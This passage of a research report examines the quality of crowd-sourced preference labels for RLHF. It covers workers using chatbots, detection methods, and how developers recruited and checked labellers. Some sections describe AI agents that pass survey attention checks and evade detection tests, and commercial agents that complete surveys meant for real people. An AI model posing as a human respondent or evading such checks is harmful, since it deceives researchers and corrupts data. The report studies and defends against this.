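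Even when workers don't recognise gold questions, these test only the easiest part of preference labelling, which is judging pairs with clear answers. In the Prolific experiment, the seven ordinary pairs had clear answers too, because Liu, Cai and colleagues had chosen pairs on which a reward model's confidence was above 90%. The results therefore show that accuracy on some clear pairs was correlated with accuracy on others, but not how carefully workers would judge close pairs.

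Suppose half the pairs in a batch have a clearly better response and the other half are close. A worker skims every pair, choosing the better response when it is obvious and the longer one when it isn't. This is enough to pass the hidden test questions. Half of the worker's labels depend only on length, but to the buyer the worker looks as good as someone who reads everything.

Using close pairs as gold questions wouldn't solve this cheaply. Careful people disagree about them, so the buyer might need thousands of answers from each worker to tell carelessness from a difference in taste, as the calculations in the section on economic theory showed. The buyer could ask workers to explain their choices on close pairs and have an expert read a sample of the explanations. That would test the workers' judgement more directly, but it would make each label slower and more expensive, and a worker could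 ask a chatbot to write the explanation.

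## Measurements of workers using AI to do their tasks

In June 2023, an estimated 33% to 46% of the summaries that a small group of Mechanical Turk workers submitted looked like ChatGPT's writing (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Later estimates for crowd workers range from under 1% to 84%, depending on the site and on what the researchers counted as AI use. These estimates come from surveys and writing tasks. Nobody appears to have measured how often workers use AI to choose between two AI responses, which leaves much less evidence than using it to write a paragraph.

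### A summarising task in 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They chose this task partly because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so their estimate of AI use is probably higher than it would be for most other tasks.

Researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to recognise AI text. They gave it summaries that workers had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and 320 that they generated with ChatGPT. The classifier was right on 99% of the examples it hadn't seen in training. They then ran it on 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It rated 21 (46%) as more likely than not to be AI text, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely. With so few summaries, the 46% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

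Records of what the workers typed and pasted gave some independent support for the classifier's labels. Five summaries contained no pasted text, and the classifier labelled all five as human-written. Of the 13 that contained pasted text but shared little wording with the original abstract, it labelled ten as AI-written.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on Prolific that July, estimated that about a third of 168 workers used AI on the same task. In a second experiment with 720 people, the estimate was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% when the researchers asked people directly not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image to stop them copying the text. Workers' admissions were unreliable, because only 11 of the 31 people caught by the strictest rules, such as finding leftover text from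 ChatGPT's website, said they had used AI.

The suspected AI summaries kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for the human ones, but they were also much more similar to one another. Both experiments took place within a year of ChatGPT's release, so they are a poor guide to current rates of AI use.

### A survey on two sites in 2025

Xu and Malkin (2026) compared the two sites in more detail in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. In July and August 2025, they recruited 250 people in the US for a survey about drones and privacy, with multiple-choice and written-answer questions. Everyone had an approval rate above 98%, and the Mechanical Turk workers also had at least 100 approved tasks. They paid $1.25 for a five-minute version of the survey and $2.50 for a ten-minute one.

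The survey page recorded typing, copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin flagged people as likely AI users if they did any of the following:

- copied a passage of at least ten words from the survey and pasted one of at least ten words from elsewhere
- pasted text at least once for every written question
- pasted words from a chatbot's own interface, such as "Ask ChatGPT"
- said at the end that they had used AI.

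| Version of the survey | Site | People | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Five minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes, with copying and pasting blocked | Mechanical Turk | 51 | At least 27.5%, judged differently |

The gap between the sites is far too large to be due to chance. With about 50 people in each group, the underlying rate for the standard version could be between 2% and 19% on Prolific and between 70% and 93% on Mechanical Turk. The differences among the three Prolific groups could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether a longer survey or a polite request affects AI use.

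Some workers may have ticked the box admitting AI use at random, but this would hardly change the result. On the standard Mechanical Turk version, 19 people ticked it, and the copying and pasting rules had already flagged 17 of them. Without the other two, the rate would still be about 80%.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the 49 accounts belonged to 49 different people. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants in the standard version had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. This could mean that a few people were running many accounts. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker IDs on Facebook, and reports that some apparent bots were really people in other countries who spoke little English. Such workers would have had an obvious reason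 to use a chatbot on a survey that asked for written answers. The 83.7% is therefore a safer estimate for accounts than for people.

Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered suspected AI use, but 29.4% of the resulting responses were poor. Some workers answered written questions with just "yes" or "no", and one answered "traffic jam" to a question about combining personal data. Also, 13.7% of responses had no typing records, possibly because those workers had disabled the code that blocked pasting. Xu and Malkin had to judge AI use in this group by reading the answers and checking the remaining records, so the 27.5% isn't directly comparable with the 83.7%.

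### Careless clicks and slow answers

In the other four groups, 67.4% of the 46 flagged participants correctly answered a multiple-choice question that tested whether they had understood a paragraph, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin found that chatbots answered the question correctly, so at least some flagged participants probably answered it themselves without reading the paragraph.

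But 41 of the 46 were on Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 other participants were on Prolific. The comparison is therefore mostly between the two sites and can't show that AI users are less careful than other people on the same site.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* studied 928 people on Prolific that summer. The researchers flagged people who pasted text or typed far too little to have produced their answers, then checked each case by hand. About 9% of participants appeared to have had outside help, from AI or another source. The suspected AI users did better than other participants, by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but were less consistent when they answered several questions about the same trait on a rating scale.

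Both studies are consistent with workers using a chatbot for the writing and clicking carelessly through the other questions, although neither can confirm it. The careless clicking may be the greater concern for a buyer of preference labels, because workers give those labels by clicking.

Flagged participants in Xu and Malkin's survey weren't faster either. They took a median of 606.5 seconds on the five-minute questions, compared with 372 for everyone else, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The $1.25 payment works out to about $7.40 an hour for flagged participants and $12.10 for the others. Flagged participants may have been doing other tasks at the same time, as overlapping tasks in Hara and colleagues' logs suggest some Mechanical Turk workers did, or they may have wanted to save effort more than time.

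### AI agents on Mechanical Turk and Prolific

Workers can also hand the whole task to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser by itself. Westwood (2025) built one for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. It passed nearly all the standard attention checks he gave it, kept its answers consistent with an invented age, income and education, and typed with realistic mistakes.

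In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that an AI agent's ability to pass a survey doesn't show that agents are common. On a site that checks identities, an agent also needs an account with a believable history and has to avoid detection across many surveys. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but they are right to distinguish whether agents can pass surveys from how often they take them. Two later studies measured how often agents seemed to be answering.

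In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 possible tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents. This showed which tests people failed by mistake. They kept five, including checks for unnatural typing and instructions in transparent text that only software could read. At least one of the five was failed by 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% of those on Prolific (not significantly higher) and 41% of workers recruited from Mechanical Turk through CloudResearch.

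*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents on ten sites. An automated check detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less on every other site. The responses it caught looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific paid for the study and built the check. Westwood objected that nobody outside the company could verify the results, because Prolific hadn't let other researchers use it.

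| Study | What counted as a sign of AI | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Copying and pasting, or admitting AI use | 83.7% | 8% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Failing any of five tests for agents | 41% | 6% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Failing Prolific's automated check | 11–16% | 1% or less |

The three studies' estimates of AI use differ because their methods detect different things. Someone who reads a survey, asks ChatGPT to write the answers and pastes them in counts as using AI under Xu and Malkin's rules, but may pass a test designed to catch software working alone. In all three studies, suspected AI use was much higher on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific.

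Counting any copying or pasting as a sign of AI use would give higher figures for Prolific too. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45% of people in a small Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with a written question. One answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But people also copy text to look up a word or save a draft, so 45% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted at least once, while the researchers' stricter rules flagged 23%.

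### The limits of detection

Researchers often have to rely on weak signs that workers used AI. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI text in their data. This figure doesn't measure how many workers use AI, because researchers can miss AI text and those worried about the problem may have been more likely to respond.

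Among the 44, the most common warning signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 people. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI users tended to be slower. Style will also become less useful for detecting AI use if workers ask chatbots for plainer answers.

Measurements can also overstate AI use. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, researchers who had reported possible bots in their Prolific data accept that the response-time patterns they relied on weren't enough to establish that bots were present.

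Xu and Malkin could not verify which workers had used AI. Their rules would miss a worker who photographed the screen and retyped a chatbot's answer, and would wrongly flag a worker who wrote every answer in a separate document. They also studied only one survey topic in one country.

A February 2026 test ran three commercial agents on a survey, 90 times each. Gemini refused every time because the consent form indicated that the survey was for real people. Claude finished 35 runs and Perplexity 28. When the survey included a request not to use AI, Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity finished only seven runs. Such a request is therefore worth including, even though workers could switch to an agent that is less likely to refuse. The agents also nearly always said they were AI when a survey question asked them.

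Cost also limits the use of agents for now. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. The tests never caught the final version, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. A batch of preference labels repeats the same simple page hundreds of times, so an agent built for it could cost much less per dollar earned.

### AI use in preference labelling

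Some evidence suggests that workers on AI training projects have used chatbots. Futurism describes internal Scale AI documents, obtained by the magazine Inc., that listed "GPT-generated thought processes" among the spam that contractors submitted in 2023 and 2024. The documents concern written work, and Futurism's report does not give the share of submissions that were AI-generated.

The methods that caught AI users in surveys mostly won't work on preference labels. Xu and Malkin's main rules depended on people pasting text into the form, but a worker who asks a chatbot which response is better only has to click on its choice. The buyer could record when workers copy text from the page, but this could also flag careful workers who copy a sentence to check a fact, and it would miss workers who give the chatbot a screenshot.

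Ordinary quality checks could make using a chatbot more attractive to workers. Suppose a worker needs 25 seconds to copy a pair of responses into a chatbot and read its answer. At $0.20 a comparison, the worker earns $28.80 an hour, compared with $48 from always choosing the longer response and $12 from careful work. If the buyer adds gold questions in which the shorter response is clearly better, workers who choose by length fail but those using a good chatbot pass, which makes the chatbot the best-paid shortcut left.

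*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find workers who copy AI labels. The method extends Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule, which subtracts the agreement that would be expected anyway. The buyer has an AI model label the pairs and groups them by its label. Within each group, the buyer compares how often two workers agree on the same pair with how often their answers match on different pairs.

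Suppose one group contains pairs where the model chose the first response. On half of these pairs, 90% of careful people also choose the first response, and on the other half they split evenly.

| Two workers | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 66% | 58% | 0.08 |
| One careful, one copying the model | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Both copying the model | 100% | 100% | 0 |

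The copiers agree more often only because they give the same answer throughout the group. The careful workers get a positive score because they both notice differences between pairs that the model's answer doesn't reflect.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested a method of scoring workers on 10,461 comparisons of AI responses that people on Prolific had labelled. They replaced some of the real workers with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. Under their method, a real worker outscored a simulated cheat 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% under a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and 68% under the Dawid-Skene method. Dawid-Skene did worse as more workers copied GPT-4, as it does when workers share any shortcut.

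This doesn't show how many of the original workers had used AI, because the researchers treated all of them as honest. The method works best when the buyer picks the same model the copiers used, and it may miss workers who read the responses and combine their own judgement with the model's output. A careful worker whose choices happened to match the model's would score as badly as a copier. The five models tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, and the method would be worse at separating copiers from honest workers if newer models predict people's choices more closely.

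### What a copied preference leaves out

When a worker copies a chatbot's choice, the buyer gets a machine's opinion instead of the human one they paid for. In the goldfish example, 73% of careful readers prefer poem A. The next table shows how A's share of the votes changes if some labellers copy a chatbot that always makes the same choice. The copying rates are examples taken from the surveys and writing tasks above, not estimates for preference labelling.

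| Labellers who copy the chatbot | A's share if the chatbot prefers A | A's share if it prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 75% | 67% |
| 33% | 82% | 49% |
| 84% | 96% | 12% |

Suppose labellers' own judgments favour response A over response B by a score gap of 1. If more than about 32% of labellers instead copy a chatbot that prefers B, the reward model learns the wrong order. If the chatbot prefers A, the reward model learns the right order, but the labels hide much of the disagreement. With a third of labellers copying, the reward model learns a gap of about 1.5, and an expert who also prefers A would not notice the problem.

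AI can also influence workers' labels when it only suggests answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested AI suggestions with 410 people doing subjective labelling tasks. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. AI models graded against these labels scored much higher than they did against labels from people working alone. A developer who tested a reward model on such labels could conclude that it predicted human preferences well when it was partly predicting another model's.

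### When AI help is acceptable

Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all AI use as cheating, because some studies could benefit from it. Of the 120 researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question about acceptable uses, 61 described situations in which limited help would be fine, such as correcting grammar or answering factual questions. Only 14 said workers should never use AI. One argument for a ban was that researchers who would accept AI answers have no reason to hire people.

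AI may be a better choice than crowd workers for some labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared AI models with 165 crowd workers on classifying texts from published studies. The models' agreement with the human labels closely followed how much people agreed with each other, on both easy and hard tasks. The crowd workers' agreement was consistently lower, even though the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to discourage AI use.

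Whether the same is true of preferences depends on what the developer wants the labels for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a view in which labellers extend the designers' judgement, so a good label is the one the designers would have given. On that view, it matters little who or what applies the designers' rules, as long as the label is right. But a developer who wants to know which answers people like can't learn that from a chatbot's guess, however well the chatbot follows instructions.

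Workers can also get help from AI without letting it choose for them. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), people on Prolific compared two possible actions by an AI assistant and judged whether either one leaked private information. They first had to submit a preference and a written explanation. They then saw an AI summary of the information in each response, which didn't say which response was better, and could revise their answers. The summary could help a labeller who had missed a detail, while the buyer still had the choice made before it appeared. This procedure doesn't stop a worker from consulting another chatbot before the first answer.

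The guidelines for human labellers in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) discussed the use of language models and web search. A buyer who allows these tools needs workers to report when they use them, but workers who expect to lose pay for admitting it have a reason to hide it.

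## What AI developers reported about the people who labelled their data

The companies that pioneered training on human preferences soon stopped relying on an anonymous crowd. In 2020, OpenAI paid its labellers by the hour, trained them and answered their questions. Anthropic used Mechanical Turk, but about 20 workers produced most of its labels. Both companies described these arrangements in detail, while more recent model reports contain much less about labellers. The agreement rates in the early papers don't show which company had the best labels, because people can disagree out of carelessness or because they have different preferences.

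### Summaries that copied the original

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models, some of which summarised news articles and Reddit posts. OpenAI bought the labels through Scale AI, whose freelancers read four summaries of each text and picked the best. The main summarising models learned from 60,000 of these choices. The paper gives no pay rates.

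Scale AI checked the freelancers with a form of gold question. It first taught the task to a few trusted labellers, using written instructions and about 100 examples from the researchers. It then mixed items on which several of these labellers agreed into the freelancers' ordinary tasks, and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

As training went on, the hidden questions became recognisable, because they still contained summaries from the original model while the ordinary tasks contained summaries from the newer one. Labels were also used for training soon after they arrived, so the reward model might already have been trained on a careless worker's labels by the time Scale AI caught the worker.

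The trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarising news articles. Labellers strongly preferred these copies to summaries that people had written.

| Labellers' preference | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model over a human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| The text's first three sentences over a human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
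| Trained model over the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were saving time by mainly looking for copied sentences. Labellers were told to mark down summaries that added information, but not summaries that copied. Checking that a sentence appears in the article is quicker than checking a paraphrase, which requires understanding both versions. If they did take this shortcut, the summariser would learn to copy.

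Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked each model's summaries of 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles. The copying model's summaries were accurate for 26 posts and 29 articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. So labellers may have rewarded copying because it was the easiest way to be accurate. But this doesn't explain why they preferred copied text to summaries written by people.

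Later evidence supports the suspicion for Reddit posts more than for news. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues supervised their labellers much more closely for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). These labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed with them. But simple copying did badly on Reddit posts. The two projects set different length limits for summaries, so the comparison isn't exact.

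The agreement rates from 2019 are also consistent with labellers using the same shortcut. On Reddit posts, two labellers picked the same summary 46% of the time, while a labeller and a researcher did so only 38% of the time. If the labellers had only made random mistakes, they would have agreed more with the researchers than with each other, because the researchers were more consistent and agreed with one another 61% of the time. When choosing the happiest continuation of a story, labellers did agree more with researchers (44%) than with each other (38%). The samples were small, so the gap on Reddit posts could be due to chance. The paper's main text mislabels some of these rates, so the figures here come from the breakdown in its appendix.

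Labellers couldn't stop a training run that had gone wrong. In the story task, a coding error once reversed the reward, so the model learned to write whatever labellers rated lowest. The researchers had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

### Hourly pay and closer contact

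For the 2020 project, OpenAI hired labellers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour to compare summaries. New labellers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. To stay, they had to meet minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers. The speed requirement put some pressure on them to hurry, but working faster than required earned them nothing extra.

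The task made it harder for labellers to skip the reading. They wrote down what they understood each of two summaries to mean before seeing the original post, and then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labellers with one another. Labellers could ask questions in a chat room, and sometimes discussed disagreements with researchers by video call. OpenAI dismissed the weakest performers.

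On the comparisons that researchers had checked most, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Agreement between researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, perhaps because one had missed something or one persuaded the other.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that taking the most common answer from three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually bought one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Leaving out labellers with lower agreement rates didn't improve the reward model. Once a developer has trained its labellers and dismissed the worst, the remaining disagreement may contain useful information about difficult pairs.

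This approach was expensive because producing the project's 64,832 comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time and a lot of researchers' time. The project doesn't show how much of the improvement came from hourly pay, because OpenAI also used larger models, prepared the Reddit posts differently and collected labels in batches.

Even with careful labelling, the reward model was more biased towards long summaries than people were. When labellers improved a summary in a way that made it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

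### A four-part test for 40 contractors

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They had to judge responses to all kinds of requests, some of them sensitive, so candidates first took a test with four parts:

1. They flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political content, in examples that the researchers had already labelled.
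2. They ranked several responses to the same request, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. They wrote responses to sensitive requests, which the researchers scored out of seven.
4. They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on each of the first two parts and a score of six on the third. These limits were flexible, and the final choice was subjective.

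The 75% standard was demanding if the test pairs were as difficult as those in the 2020 project, where researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons. A test like this partly selects people who share the researchers' tastes, which suits a developer who wants labellers to apply its own standards, but not one who wants to learn what the public prefers. The test also measures people while they are applying for the job, when they have a strong reason to be careful.

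Contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A contractor who ranks nine responses labels 36 pairs and reads nine texts, instead of the 72 they would read if each pair were a separate task. But one careless ranking can make many of those 36 labels wrong.

OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired an unscreened group from the same suppliers, whose members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The unscreened group might have been more careful, judged clearer comparisons or taken the same shortcuts more often. The two rates alone aren't enough to tell which of these explains the difference.

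Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether their model had learned only the preferences of particular contractors. They split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out of training with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training. So most of what the models learned was common to the contractors, although that could include a shortcut they shared. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Overall, they said they enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair.

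### Anthropic's spot-checks of writing

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic relied more on Mechanical Turk. They invited US workers with Masters status to hold conversations with an AI model. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response.

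Anthropic selected workers by spot-checking their writing, not their choices between AI responses, because it expected people who wrote well and had interesting conversations to be better judges too. This gave workers a reason to write well but little reason to choose carefully. The researchers concentrated on the roughly 20 most active workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and picked those with the most varied and sophisticated conversations. They eventually had about 30 regular workers, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, and talked to them daily on Slack, a messaging service.

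The two halves of the group allow a rough comparison between piece rates on Mechanical Turk and hourly pay on Upwork. Anthropic tried to keep everyone's pay well above California's minimum wage, and paid more per task when a slower model made the task take longer. In a typical week, the Mechanical Turk half produced 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons. Bai and colleagues explain that these workers chose to do more tasks and had an incentive to keep conversations quick. Their impression was that very good conversations were easier to encourage on Upwork, but this doesn't show how well each half chose between responses.

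Workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, a rate the researchers called poor. Some of the disagreement probably came from carelessness. Workers had detailed instructions to be very suspicious of links because the AI often invented web addresses, but they still often preferred responses with links that didn't work, a mistake they could have caught in seconds.

Anthropic still got useful models from these labels. In one test, workers preferred its model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues advise caution about this result. Workers from the same pool had also made the choices used to train the model. Researchers have since re-analysed the labels, as the next section describes.

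### More than a million comparisons

*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, collected 1,418,091 comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models, about 22 times as many as OpenAI collected for its 2020 summarising project. Meta bought the labels through outside vendors in weekly batches. Labellers wrote a request, chose the better of two responses, and marked how much better it was on a four-level scale.

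Candidates had to pass four tests:

- a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing
- 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, with at least 80% agreement with Meta's criteria
- 31 questions on grading and ranking responses, of which they had to match Meta's team on more than 26
- written answers to at least six of 18 requests, with an average score above four.

A labeller who matched Meta's team on 27 of the 31 test questions agreed with the team 87% of the time, well above the rate at which OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other. Either Meta's test questions were clearer than typical comparisons, or the people who passed had tastes unusually similar to the team's. The appendix on labelling doesn't give the labellers' pay or how many there were.

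Touvron and colleagues found that data from different platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different model performance. Content managers reviewed the data before Meta used it, but their criteria, such as correct grammar and following the request, mostly applied to written answers.

The reward model had trouble learning from close comparisons. It predicted the labeller's choice on helpfulness 80.7% of the time when the labeller marked one response as significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when the difference was negligible or the labeller was unsure. Labellers may have guessed on the close pairs, or they may have read both responses carefully and preferred different things.

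Meta also trained its safety reward model on Anthropic's comparisons of harmful responses, so choices that Mechanical Turk workers made for Anthropic influenced Meta's model a year later.

### Why the agreement rates can't be ranked

| Project | Hired through | Pay | Screening | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Scale AI | Not given | Hidden test questions | 38% to 44% with researchers, choosing from four options |
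| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Upwork, Scale, Lionbridge | Hourly | Paid training, then minimum speed and agreement | 77% with researchers |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Upwork, Scale AI | Rate not given | Four-part test | 72.6% with each other |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | Per task or hourly | Spot-checks of writing | About 63% with researchers |
| Touvron and colleagues, 2023 | Vendors | Not given | Four tests | No comparable figure |

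The 2019 rates look worst partly because labellers had four options, so guessing would match only 25% of the time instead of 50%. A rough correction measures how far each rate is above guessing:

corrected agreement = (observed rate − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

After correction for chance, agreement between OpenAI's labellers and its researchers on Reddit summaries rose from 17% in 2019 to 54% in 2020. Agreement among the researchers was about the same in both projects (48% and 46%), so easier comparisons probably don't explain the labellers' improvement. This is good evidence that the labellers' judgements came much closer to the researchers'.

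Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is harder. In the model from the section on economic theory, expected agreement with an expert is (1 + cη) / 2, so a rate of 63% means that c × η is 0.26. Two very different groups of workers could produce this figure:

| Workers | Share judged carefully (η) | How one-sided the pairs are (c) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful people judging close pairs | 100% | 0.26 | 63% |
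| People who guess on about half the pairs | 48% | 0.54 | 63% |

The first group would be doing what the developer asked, on pairs only slightly clearer than the goldfish poems. The second group would be guessing on half its comparisons. Workers who always chose the longer response could also score 63%.

Bai and colleagues asked workers to review one another's conversations. Workers who raised harder subjects often got lower agreement scores because the AI's two responses were harder to choose between, so ranking workers by agreement would have penalised some of the people whose conversations Anthropic most wanted. The researchers also tried judging workers by how well they reviewed others, but the results didn't match their own spot-checks.

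Agreement rates can vary with difficulty even within one project. In OpenAI's 2020 project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. When Meta had people rate finished models, agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, a statistic that allows for chance agreement. It was lower when the two models being compared were about equally good. The form of the question matters too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites evidence that people's ratings of single responses often imply different preferences from their rankings.

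A developer can learn more by having two researchers label each pair independently, then comparing how often they agree with each other and how often the labellers agree with them. If the researchers agree with each other far more often, the labellers' disagreement with them isn't simply due to pairs being too close to call. The gap could still come from unclear instructions or a difference in taste, so someone has to read the disputed pairs.

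### Were the labellers barely filtered strangers?

Commenters on an AI alignment forum disagreed about how much care went into labelling data. One argued that training on human feedback mostly meant having Mechanical Turk workers think about each item for a few seconds, and complained that papers rarely described the people who gave the feedback.

A researcher who had worked on *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project that trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, called this description mostly wrong. The researcher cited the published selection procedures for *WebGPT* and InstructGPT. *WebGPT*'s contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree. They had a 17-page manual, completed a trial that someone checked by hand, and spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison. At $12 an hour, each comparison costs $2, ten times the $0.20 in the earlier examples.

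The critic conceded that "a few seconds" was wrong and that the selection details were public, but still saw little difference between Mechanical Turk workers and people hired through Upwork or Scale AI, since many Mechanical Turk workers also had degrees. In the critic's view, developers still relied on people who had little background in the subject, received brief training and spent a few minutes on each item.

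For *WebGPT*, OpenAI hired 10 contractors through Upwork and 46 through Surge AI, a labelling company, and paid them by the hour. The contractors agreed with researchers 74% of the time, and five of them supplied about half the data.

The critic's description fits Anthropic's 2022 project better, since most of its labels came from Mechanical Turk workers whose choices it hadn't tested. But the company still knew its main workers and talked to them every day. The critic's broader concern applies wherever the labellers came from, because a conscientious person with ten minutes may still miss an error in a subject they don't know.

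### What developers disclose now

Developers have become less open about their labellers. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined the public documents for six families of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen), the newest model being GPT-5, from August 2025. Across the whole period, developers usually explained what they had asked labellers to do, but gave few details about how they chose and trained them, or how labellers' backgrounds might affect the data. Chalkidis found that developers often don't disclose in recent documents how they collected human feedback, and warned that this could hide the labour involved.

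Meta was already reporting less about its labellers by 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes its collection of preference labels as similar to Llama 2's. It adds that labellers could edit their preferred response to improve it, and that Meta checked the data and gave labellers feedback.

Developers may say little about labellers partly because they now also train their models on feedback generated by AI. But Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the exact balance of human and AI preferences behind the latest models. So when a report doesn't mention labellers, the developer may have used few of them or chosen not to describe them.

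*PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, describes how the developers recruited labellers from their own organisations and through KODA.AI, a contractor chosen by competitive tender. Every labeller first completed 100 gold questions, and only those whose answers matched the experts' often enough could start the real work.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that many pairs in its data were extremely ambiguous. The labellers gave priority to pairs with more objective answers, which AI models had already checked in batches, and discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better. This saves time and should raise agreement rates even if labellers are no more careful, but it removes many of the close calls on which a developer might most want human judgement.

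Outsiders can rarely check these accounts against the labels. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully public human preference data and a description of how its developers collected it. Standard labelling contracts often forbid buyers from publishing what they make with the data. The largest recent public sets of human preferences made for training models are the HelpSteer datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA.

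## Audits of preference datasets and the effect of bad labels on models

When researchers re-check public preference datasets, they find many labels that other people disagree with and some that the original labeller would not repeat. Random mistakes mostly make a reward model less certain, and developers can often compensate by buying more labels. Shortcuts that many labellers share do more damage, because the reward model learns them and training then exaggerates them. AI models can supply labels far more cheaply than people, but they have their own biases.

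### People who contradict themselves

Some labels may not record a preference at all, argue Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses preference labels. They divide people's answers into four types:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but has to answer.
- A constructed preference is an opinion that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so different wording could change it.
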